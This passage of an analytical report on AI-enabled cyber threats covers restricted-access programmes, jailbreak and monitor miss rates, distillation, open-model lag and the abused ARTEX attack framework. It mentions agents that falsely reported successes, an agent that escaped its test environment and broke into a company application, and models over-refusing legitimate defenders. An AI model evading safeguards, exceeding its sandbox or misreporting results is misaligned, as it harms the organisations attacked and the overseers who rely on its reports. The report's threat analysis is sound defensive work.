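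The first three combine into an estimate of how much exposure remains. Suppose *A* attackers want access each year and the developer wrongly approves a share *f* of them. The programme has *N* honest accounts, of which attackers take over a share *t*, and monitoring misses a share *m* of the misuse. If each stolen account serves one attacker, the remaining exposure, as a share of what public access would allow, is:

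*m* × (*f* + *t* × *N* / *A*)

In an invented example, 1,000 attackers seek access to a programme with 5,000 accounts. Verification wrongly approves 1% of the attackers, attackers take over 0.4% of the accounts, and monitoring misses 20% of misuse. Ten attackers therefore get approved and twenty steal an account. Monitoring misses six of these thirty, so exposure is 0.6% (six of the 1,000 attackers), below the 1.5% target that Anterola and colleagues proposed. If the programme grows to 25,000 accounts and every rate stays the same, attackers take over 100 accounts. Monitoring then misses 22 of 110 attackers, and exposure rises to 2.2%, above the target.

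The developer in this example is as careful as before, but it now fails to meet its target because it admitted more defenders. This matters for OpenAI, which wants as many legitimate defenders as possible in its programmes and says thousands already take part in Daybreak. To expand these programmes safely, OpenAI would have to keep lowering either the takeover rate or the share of misuse it misses.

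The formula treats all attackers as equally dangerous, so it overstates how much the control reduces risk. Those who pass a check or steal a well-protected account are probably the more capable ones. A broker could also sell one stolen account to several people.

How much misuse a monitor fails to prevent depends heavily on how fast it detects an attack compared with how fast the attack unfolds. If the developer had detected GTG-50029 after one day instead of a month, it would have prevented most of the campaign. Detection after one day would have been too late to stop the ShinyHunters affiliates who took over a company's cloud systems in three hours. A monitor that eventually catches 95% of misuse may therefore prevent a much smaller share of the fastest attacks.

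The threat model should include refusals of legitimate work, which the formula leaves out. If the hospital can't get help to find and fix its own security flaws, its attackers are more likely to succeed.

### Which figures exist

There seem to be no public rates for the first two measures. OpenAI describes its checks but doesn't report how many bad applicants pass them or how many members lose control of their accounts. Hardware security keys should reduce takeovers by people who have stolen a password, but they protect only the login, not an API key that is already exposed. The outside evidence on takeovers consists of cases like those above, and none that Anthropic describes involves the takeover of an account in a verified programme.

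In OpenAI's test for missed misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get round its cyber restrictions and let through the other 8.5%. But attacking models wrote those requests specifically to defeat OpenAI's older models, and OpenAI ran the test without the monitoring that ordinary customers face. The 8.5% is therefore neither the share of real attackers who succeed nor an upper limit on that share.

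An attacker can also choose another model. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra that OpenAI treats as High, refused 79.8% of the same kind of requests. But it is a much weaker tool. On a set of recently disclosed flaws, it produced working exploits at most 5.5% of the time, compared with 31.5% for Astra.

OpenAI also hired four private organisations to look for ways past all the safeguards together, and none found one that met its criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searchers, who had the advantage of seeing the model's reasoning and the internal rules, did find new ones, which OpenAI says it has addressed. OpenAI also tests its misuse monitor on difficult examples, some from real traffic and some invented. These tests can show whether the monitor recognises misuse the testers thought of, but only later investigations can show how much real misuse it missed.

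A user can also divide harmful work into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI includes this tactic in its threat model for Astra and tries to judge whole operations and campaigns, but it gives no figure for how often it succeeds.

The clearest figures on both missed misuse and refused legitimate work come from biology. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

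Whether that is a good exchange depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose 100 out of every 10,000 are harmful. Sol would refuse about 66 of those and 99 harmless ones, while Astra would refuse about 83 and 465. Astra would stop 17 more harmful requests at a cost of 366 more refusals of honest people, or about 22 for each. If one of the 17 could have led to an epidemic, this is a bargain. If most came from curious students, it is a poor one. (The real cost is lower if SecureBio's harmless requests were harder to judge than everyday ones.)

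### Time and cost

The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time. Before the release of GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. The model also helped to build exploits for 948 Linux flaws, 588 of which were previously unknown. If OpenAI had put the model straight on a public API, criminals could have started looking for the same flaws that day.

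A head start only helps if people install the fixes. CyberScoop, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, reported that the owners had patched all the flaws OpenAI described. CNA reported more cautiously that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes, and that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical Linux findings along with proposed patches. Even a finished patch has to reach the hospital's computers, and in 2025 the median organisation took 43 days to fully fix the actively exploited flaws that Verizon tracked. That organisation would have benefited somewhat from a two-month head start but very little from a two-week one.

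Restricting access also makes attacks more expensive and increases the risk of exposure, because attackers have to forge an identity, buy an account or break into a company that has access. A fraudster who expects to make $2,000 won't spend $5,000 on a verified account, but an attacker seeking $2 million might. So a threat model should assume that the remaining attackers are fewer but better funded.

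### The cost to defenders

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the safeguards removed, which don't require an application for access.

OpenAI has responded by admitting more defenders, using clear criteria and automated checks so that it doesn't have to decide case by case who deserves protection. This largely works for those who get in. Blue raises completion to 100% for finding, analysing and patching flaws, and it removes most refusals when a defender wants to prove that a flaw is real. The researchers' complaint still holds for more advanced work, for which they need Red.

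The hospital may have more trouble because its small team has to apply, explain its work and manage security keys. OpenAI also warned in April that it may limit access to its permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't retain, or who reach the models through another company's platform. A hospital trying to protect patient records could easily fall into both groups. Large software companies have staff to deal with these conditions, so a programme can serve the security industry well and still miss many of the organisations that criminals attack.

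### What restriction leaves untouched

The attackers in Anthropic's September report used models that anyone could buy, and GTG-50029 used them without paying. Ordinary crime accounts for about $49.7 billion of the $67.9 billion in annual harm that Anterola and colleagues calculated. If attackers can get the same help with it from models that stay on public APIs, that harm would remain however well a developer guarded its best model. Cutting the other $18.2 billion to 1.5% of its former level would reduce the total by only about 26%.

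Restricted access was never meant to stop phishing. Developers have other controls for that, including blocked requests, monitoring and bans, which also apply to public models. These controls work best on visibly harmful requests. A request for ransomware is suspicious in itself, but a fraudulent invoice reads much like a real one. The hospital's team could therefore assume that restricted access substantially reduces the risk from attacks that need new exploits, but does very little to reduce the risk from phishing emails sent to its accounts department.

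## How quickly restricted capabilities become widely available

The value of holding a model back depends on how long other people take to build an equally capable one without restrictions. A six-week delay may be too short for a hospital even to install the available fixes, but a year would give it time to replace old equipment.

For cyberattacks, the best public measurement comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. (People can use a closed model only through interfaces that its developer controls.)

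### How AISI measured the lag

AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad) released in June 2026. Each model attempted each of 70 short tasks five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The 18 easiest tasks suit someone like a data analyst who knows little about security, and the eight hardest usually need more than ten years' experience.

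AISI then looked for closed models with similar average success rates and counted the months between the release dates. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in February, so its lag was four months. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The upper end of the "4 to 7 months" range comes from The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at cyber tasks. V4-Pro therefore lagged the best closed models by more than seven months on this test, so the range describes only the best open model of the time. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such tests. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks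 the security skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the lag seems to have shortened. It may be slightly shorter still, because AISI didn't tune its setup to get the most out of the open models.

Comparing release dates gives the lag on the day the open model comes out, when the lag is shortest. The lag then grows until somebody releases a better open model. In mid-July, an attacker using GLM-5.2 had roughly the ability that closed models had reached five months earlier, in February.

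AISI limits its conclusion to cyber because it tested nothing else, and lags vary between abilities. Edwards and Emberson (2026), of the research organisation Epoch AI, compared open and closed models on a general index that combines many tests. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, they report an average lag of four months since January, up from three in an October 2025 estimate. On Epoch AI's separate cyber index, the best open model in October 2026 was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which lagged by 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). The lag was about seven months in Epoch's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly from photographs. The hospital's team can use the cyber figures for attacks on its network, but it would be guessing if it applied them to persuasive fraud.

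### A forecast with a date

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, became the first model to complete The Last Ones. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, the first of them should complete it between August and November, a forecast we can then check. In June, the AISI official Andrew Strait said that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). That would mean September to November.

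UK AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July that Kimi K3 had completed the attack once, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. If it did, the open-weight model came out three to four months after the restricted one.

AISI did not make this forecast itself. It warned that the lag it had measured couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump in ability it saw in April. Requiring only a single completion is also the most lenient test of whether a model has caught up.

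| Test | Closed models | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version: 3 of 10 attempts | 1 of 10 attempts |
| Average progress in The Last Ones | Mythos Preview in April: 22 of 32 steps | 17 of 32 steps |
| Reaching the most severe stage when exploiting a known browser flaw | Leading models in July: 20 of 41 flaws on average | 0 of 41 flaws |

The forecast therefore came true early if judged by a single completion, but Kimi K3 had not matched Mythos Preview's average progress. The browser comparison sets a higher standard because it uses the best closed models of July, not April, but Kimi K3's score of zero still leaves it far behind. One success in ten may be enough for a gang that already has access to a small, weakly defended network. The open model would have been much less useful to a gang that needs to write new browser exploits.

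The capability also became available on a public API much faster. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. AISI dates GPT-5.5's jump in ability to April too, and OpenAI sold the model to ordinary customers with safeguards. The hospital's threat model should include two dates, one for when attackers can pay to use an ability with safeguards and a later one for when they can download it without them.

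AISI's Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted attack route, now offers a harder test of the forecast. In results AISI reported in December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run with their safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would mean an open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy comes out between January and April 2027.

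Google's red team, which tests the company's own systems by attacking them, expects a slightly later date. In August 2026 it estimated that open models would match the leading closed ones at offensive cyber work in 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027, according to Digital Magazin's *Googles Red Team zerlegt agentische Angriffsketten* (2026).

The comparison will be fair only if later models are tested on the same network. A configuration mistake in Zero Energy gave the Astra models a better starting position than AISI intended. If AISI corrects it, an open model could fail the new version even though it would have solved the old one.

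### Pointing a model to the right code

Sceptics have questioned how far ahead Mythos Preview was. An easy way to investigate this is to show a smaller model the faulty code behind a software flaw credited to Mythos Preview and ask what is wrong. A correct answer shows that the smaller model can recognise the flaw, but the tester has already located the faulty code, which may be most of the work of finding it.

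Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (short blocks of code), one of which has a serious flaw. A small model recognises the flaw 90% of the time, but it also reports flaws in 5% of the sound functions. If a tester shows it only the faulty function, it looks almost as good as the best model. If it examines the whole program, it produces about 500 false alarms, which take 500 hours to check at an hour each. A fair test of whether a small model can reproduce Mythos Preview's findings would include the sound functions and count the false alarms.

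Defenders already have to deal with false claims of this kind. In October 2026, hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online after the release of fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that security researchers had to check each one.

Sometimes, though, attackers know where to look, because a published fix shows roughly where the flaw was. Google found a server on which AI agents studied new fixes, wrote attacks and launched them without human involvement. The operator had connected it to several models, some of which ran locally. A test that shows a small model the faulty code is therefore poor evidence about unknown flaws but fairly good evidence about newly fixed ones. The hospital is exposed to attacks on these until it installs the fixes.

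Recognising a flaw is also easier than exploiting it. In the browser test, Kimi K3 never reached the most severe stage, even though the testers told each model which flaw to exploit. It scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The Decoder reported an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

### Catching up by training

Developers of open models can improve them through their own research. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company says it kept the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a very large body of text. If so, a company can make a model noticeably better at cyber tasks without paying to train a new one from scratch.

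A developer can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Companies often do this with their own models. Anthropic's September 2026 report accuses seven Chinese companies of doing it secretly with Claude, mostly through fake accounts and resellers.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
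| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The last column divides each total by the length of the period, counting May to July as 92 days. Alibaba's campaign is the largest Anthropic has measured. Anthropic says it peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, which is consistent with an average of 1.6 million. On the busiest day, that is about 860 exchanges per account, which a program could easily send but is too many for a person typing.

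The figures are consistent with each other, but they all come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Nobody else has the records needed to check the count or the attribution. We also can't infer how much Alibaba's Qwen models improved from the 151 million exchanges. Alibaba also used Claude for its own AI research, so some of the exchanges may never have become training data.

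Anthropic's experiments suggest that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities even when the copied answers contain little about cyberattacks or biology, because the new model learns to reason better in general. The original model's safeguards don't transfer. If this is right, a developer can't prevent these abilities from spreading just by refusing dangerous requests.

Refusals may still slow the spread of restricted capabilities. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect answers to security puzzles from Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model. Anthropic says its safeguards made the answers less useful. Zhipu's staff then switched to another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers, because they thought both models had weaker safeguards. Refusals could also help explain why Kimi K3 is weak at exploits. The Decoder suggests that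 distillation may be the cause, which would make sense if public models answer most programming questions but refuse to write exploits.

Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Withholding a model therefore seems to prevent distillation, but only until a company puts a similar model on a public API, as OpenAI did almost immediately in the case of Mythos Preview.

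### ARTEX: scaffolding without a model

Attackers can also become more capable when someone publishes better scaffolding for the models they already have. On 26 July 2026, a user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub, software that tests a network's security by attacking it. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator has to connect it to one.

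Autumn-27 intended ARTEX for authorised testing, but criminals and spies were using it by August, according to an FBI notice described in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). ARTEX works with Claude and GPT models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly ran it with models from DeepSeek's Flash family, which are cheap and fairly capable and seldom refuse requests. These attackers evidently did not need to wait for an open model that matched Mythos Preview.

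One of them was VAPOR PANDA, a group linked to China. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the systems of nine. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* (2026) reports that the group relied mainly on a DeepSeek model, with a person giving instructions in Mandarin. Another group, Storm-0940, went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

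According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), Microsoft says ARTEX uses only existing techniques and by default does not conceal its activity. Its bursts of activity stand out in a network's records, but that helps a hospital only if its staff or software can respond during the attack.

We can't tell from these cases how much of the groups' success was due to ARTEX. To find out, researchers would have to run the same model on the same simulated network with ARTEX and with simpler scaffolding. If ARTEX made a large difference, AISI's estimate of the lag would be longer than the lag in practice, because attackers could get more out of an open model than AISI did.

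### Counting exposed consoles

Autumn-27 withdrew the ARTEX code on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike first reported an attack that used it. By then, other users had made more than 12,000 copies. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Intezer found 8,427 publicly visible ARTEX control consoles between 1 June and 24 November, 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week.

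This is strong evidence that the withdrawal didn't stop ARTEX from spreading, but much weaker evidence that it made ARTEX spread faster. Intezer's figures imply that 831 consoles appeared before 8 October. Since fewer than ten a week appeared in August, nearly 800 of those must have appeared in the about five weeks before Autumn-27 acted. ARTEX was already spreading quickly, and the publicity about attacks probably attracted more users.

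The number of consoles can overstate or understate the number of attackers. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new address counts twice, and half of the consoles stayed visible for eight days or less. Many belong to researchers and authorised testers. But Intezer wouldn't see a console that a careful attacker kept off the public internet.

Other companies got lower totals:

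- Censys found 1,465 computers with a visible console in a report published on 5 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). About 650 were in two blocks of identically configured machines, which may mean that very few operators ran them. That leaves roughly 815 that look distinct.
- Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted a console at some time, of which 1,608 were still reachable, according to Shivam (2026), in *ARTEX explained*.

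These totals are consistent with Intezer's. Intezer added up the consoles it found over nearly six months, ending in late November, when about 4,200 were online in a single week. Its total of 8,427 is almost six times the 1,465 Censys reported less than three weeks earlier, partly because Intezer's figure is a running total and Censys's is a snapshot. A threat modeller who treated the whole difference as growth would overstate the rise.

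Censys also found at least one other tool that it classes as a threat on 10.6% of the same computers. The presence of another such tool might identify attackers better than a console alone, but authorised testers use many of the same tools. Even a tester with good intentions can cause harm. One researcher was using ARTEX to run a benchmark when the agent escaped its test environment and broke into an internal application at the software company WorkOS.

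Public alternatives include PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI, CAIRN and HexStrike AI, and Google has seen attackers use all four. Removing every copy of ARTEX would inconvenience its users, but similar tools would remain available. The hospital's threat model should describe what such tools do, so that it stays current when attackers switch tools.

### Falling prices

An ability can also spread because more people can afford it. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 51% chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded. But if V4-Pro lacks a skill that the attack requires, all 71 will fail at the same step.

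Real intrusions can use far more tokens than AISI's tests. VAPOR PANDA's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during one intrusion. At the prices of AISI's runs, reading that many would cost about $17 with V4-Pro and $1,190 with Opus. Both figures are rough because the price of a run also includes the text a model writes, and the group may have used another DeepSeek model. Check Point found people running large ARTEX campaigns for a few hundred dollars, although the agents still failed and sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened.

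The best closed models are also getting cheaper to use. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. As with cheaper labour, the saving matters most for small targets. A criminal who expects $300 from each victim would lose money at a cost of $429 but make a profit at $168.

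## How threat models are revised

A threat model that leaves out small victims becomes wrong once attacking them is profitable. Revising the model after every news report would leave a team little time for other work, so it needs a way to decide which reports matter. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers for Google, has published its judgements on AI often enough for outsiders to follow how and why they changed.

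### Five judgements in a year

GTIG draws on attackers' prompts to Google's Gemini model, its own tracking of hacking groups, and break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

| Edition | What attackers were doing | What GTIG had not seen |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Using malware that consults a model while it runs | Self-rewriting malware that could compromise a real network |
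| February 2026 | Using models for research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages | Breakthrough abilities among state groups or propagandists |
| May 2026 | Preparing to use an exploit that AI had helped to develop; running agents against real companies | Breakthrough abilities in influence campaigns |
| September 2026 | Having agents build and run a mass theft of credentials | Fully autonomous pipelines in use against real targets |
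| November 2026 | Having agents turn published fixes into exploits and launch them | Sophisticated attacks that are autonomous throughout |

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase" based on five malicious programs. GTIG had seen three of them in real operations and classed the other two as experimental. One of the three didn't use a model and only contained text meant to mislead AI security tools. Another stole documents in Ukraine for a Russian state group, and queried an open-weight model for the commands it needed. This was the first time GTIG had seen malware query a model in a live operation. The case is weak evidence of uplift, though, because the group could have written such simple commands into the program itself.

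The next edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for February, was more restrained. It presented new evidence connecting some requests to Gemini with later attacks. One actor looked up particular email accounts and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of them. GTIG also wrote that it had not yet seen evidence of agentic capabilities in real use, although the sentence may refer only to one tool that criminals were advertising. If it meant agents in general, Anthropic had already publicly described a counterexample, the GTG-1002 campaign, three months earlier. GTIG's statement covers only what its own team had seen, and other teams may have seen more.

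Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports two findings that gave GTIG reason to change its earlier view. Criminals were preparing to attack many victims through a previously unknown flaw, and GTIG had high confidence that a model had helped them find and exploit it. The exploit code contained tutorial-like explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of AI-written programs. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid password, and GTIG may have stopped the criminals before they used it.

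The second reason was that a suspected Chinese group had run agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. GTIG described automated searching for weaknesses but did not report a break-in at either. Agents had therefore moved from "not seen in use" to "seen in use", but there was no information yet on how well they worked.

The September edition described a criminal who had taken over an organisation's cloud systems and used agents to plan, build and run a credential-theft campaign from there in less than six hours, compromising thousands of credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). GTIG also found a server on which attackers were managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said it was now safe to assume that all attackers use AI in some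 capacity, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. This is a planning assumption, not a measurement, but a threat modeller who accepts it no longer needs separate entries for attackers with and without AI.

### What changed between September and November

In September, GTIG said it had not yet observed attackers using "fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild", as quoted by Help Net Security. Ten weeks later, GTIG reported that attackers had for the first time automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws with no human in the loop. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, treats the second statement as a reversal of the first.

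Whether it is a reversal depends on what GTIG meant in September. CyberInsider reports the earlier statement more narrowly, as covering pipelines that discover and exploit *unknown* flaws from end to end. But exploit_agent, the framework GTIG found on an attacker's server, worked from published fixes, so it targeted flaws that the software's makers already knew about. Both statements can therefore be true on the narrow reading. If GTIG meant something broader, it changed its judgement, but only for part of the attack.

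The server held scripts for the later stages of an attack, such as exploring a network and keeping access to it, but GTIG's evidence doesn't establish that an agent decided when to run them. Somebody also had to set the system up, and Help Net Security reports that it is described as a "pilot" in a comment in its configuration. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google doesn't say how many victims there were or establish that an exploit from this framework led to the theft of the data on the server. We therefore have good evidence that somebody automated the steps from a fix to an attack, but very little evidence of what they gained.

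It makes sense that attackers would automate exploitation first, because a framework that runs its own exploit can often check whether it worked. In the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, Anthropic reported that people had to check the model's claims of success.

GTIG doesn't seem to regard November as the end of the process either. It expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Counting from publication, that is mid-February to mid-May 2027. The headline gives only the early end of the range. The title of TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* overstates the evidence on exploit_agent.

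Others had claimed the same "first" before September. The Israeli security company Dream said that eight AI agents had broken into a Taiwanese government network over four days in July with minimal human oversight, according to Security Arsenal's *China-Linked APT Deploys 8 Autonomous AI Agents Against Taiwan Government Network* (2026). The JadePuffer ransomware attack also took place in July. GTIG may have defined "fully autonomous" more strictly, or may not have observed these operations itself.

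GTIG was also partly lucky in November, because the operator of exploit_agent had left the server exposed. A more careful operator could have run the same system unseen, and GTIG might then have repeated its September statement, which would have proved little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that such a system is in use and that, if it is, GTIG has a 30% chance of finding it in any given quarter. After a quarter in which GTIG finds nothing, the chance that the system is in use falls only to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.5), or 41%, which is still far too high to ignore.

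### A measurement that AISI had to revise

GTIG revises a judgement about what attackers do, whereas AISI has had to revise a measurement of what models can do.

AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves, measured by how long a human expert would need. CyberScoop says the estimate covers tasks a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

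If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table starts with a model that can complete one-hour tasks.

| Time elapsed | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 6 months | 1.7 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 9 months | 2.2 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 12 months | 2.8 hours | 5.9 hours |

The two estimates give task lengths that are hard to tell apart after three months. After a year, the February figure is more than twice the November one, and after two years the figures are about 34 hours and 8 hours. A team using the November estimate would have expected models to reach eight-hour tasks in 24 months, while the February estimate implies 14 months.

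Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend, which is sensible caution because two models that appeared at about the same time could reflect a single jump.

A separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, gives some evidence of an acceleration. The firm tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A doubling time of 5.7 months means growth by a factor of 4.3 a year, which is between AISI's two estimates.

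Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's warning that its figures don't show how the rate will change or how models would perform against defended company systems. The hospital therefore can't turn a doubling time into a chance of being hacked, but it can use one to decide how often to review its assumptions. If a yearly review was often enough when the doubling time was 8 months, the team would now need one about every 7 months (12 × 4.7/8) to allow for the same growth between reviews.

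### Which events should trigger a revision

Reviewing a threat model on a fixed schedule isn't enough, because an important change may come the week after a review. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) argues that reviewing it whenever a major model comes out may also be entirely the wrong cadence. GTIG's experience supports that view. It changed its judgements because of tools and incidents, and the groups that adopted ARTEX mostly ran it with cheap models well behind the best.

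| Event | Assumption to check first |
|---|---|
| A new model on a public API | The chance of success at steps where earlier models failed |
| A new attack tool | How many attempts each attacker can make, and how fast |
| A confirmed incident | Whichever assumption the incident contradicts |
| A price fall | The smallest victim worth attacking |
| A change in access terms | Which attackers can use an ability, and what help defenders can get |
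| An open-weight release | How many attackers a developer can still monitor or ban |

Each of these events is a reason to check an assumption, which the team should change only if it no longer holds. A new model that is better at mathematics may not change any entry. A change in access terms can lower the risk, for instance if a developer starts refusing requests that it used to accept. But the same change might take away a tool that the hospital was using to find its own flaws.

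Price deserves more attention than it usually gets. In September, GTIG called the cost of good models and computing power one of the main barriers to attackers' use of AI. If that is right, a large fall in price could help attackers more than a modest gain in model ability. Stolen access also lowers attackers' costs, because the victim pays for the usage.

Exploit counts also need careful reading. Help Net Security reports that exploits of previously unknown flaws reached 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. TechRadar gives the 2026 average as 11, so August was far above the rest of the year. One unusual month is a reason to check the September and October figures before assuming that attacks have nearly tripled. The number of published exploits is even less useful because many of them don't work.

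### A company revises its assumptions

A hypothetical company with 400 employees sells catering equipment online. Its chatbot, which runs on a rented AI model, answers customers' questions. The security team wrote down its assumptions in January 2026 and revised them in November.

| | January 2026 | November 2026 | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Only a specialist can turn a published fix into an attack | Someone with a ready-made tool can do it for simple flaws | When an investigation reveals what an attacker could do unaided |
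| Speed | Attacks begin 30 days after a fix | Attacks begin 1 to 4 days after a fix | Every three months, and after any mass attack on software the company uses |
| Cost | $5,000 of labour per attempt | Perhaps a few hundred dollars | Every six months, or when prices halve |
| Targets | Attackers pick a few large retailers | Attackers try everyone who runs the vulnerable software | Every six months, using the company's own logs |
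| Harm | $600,000 for a week's closure | Unchanged | Yearly, or when the business changes |

The evidence on speed is the strongest. In August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software before the public knew about them. Riley reports that security researchers used models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, another campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and the monitoring company GreyNoise believes the attackers behind it relied on models. In one case, they took control of the network within minutes of first gaining access.

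That campaign is also a reason to revise the entry for targets, because an attacker who can try hundreds of organisations at once doesn't need to pick the large ones. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX against organisations in finance, government, technology, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. The hospital is in a named sector and the catering company could fall under "other sectors", so neither can assume it won't be a target.

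The cost is much less certain. TechRadar reports that criminals advertise stolen model access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those rates, the VAPOR PANDA intrusion, in which planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, would have cost between $140 and $35,000. If an attempt on the company has a 2% chance of producing a $30,000 ransom, the expected income is $600. Attackers would profit at the low price and lose heavily at the high one, so the company should find out which models attackers actually use before it relies on this entry.

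The evidence supports only a partial change to the entry on attackers' skill, because GTIG says that current tools find and exploit simple flaws, and nobody has published the background of exploit_agent's operator. The company therefore still assumes that a carefully planned intrusion takes an experienced attacker. It leaves the entry on the cost of a week's closure unchanged because GTIG's findings don't cover it.

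The team can now work out which defences it needs. Suppose the company's internet-facing software has 12 serious flaws a year, and each day that attackers can exploit a flaw carries a 0.2% chance of a break-in. The company currently takes 14 days to install fixes.

| Attacks begin | Fixes installed after 14 days | Fixes installed after 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days after the fix | No exposed days | No exposed days |
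| 4 days after the fix | 120 exposed days, 21% chance of a break-in per year | No exposed days |
| 1 day after the fix | 156 exposed days, 27% | 24 exposed days, 5% |

In January, the company had no reason to hurry because it finished well before it expected attacks to start. Under the new assumption about speed, the same routine leaves it exposed for months of the year. The team could discover this without new information about its own systems.

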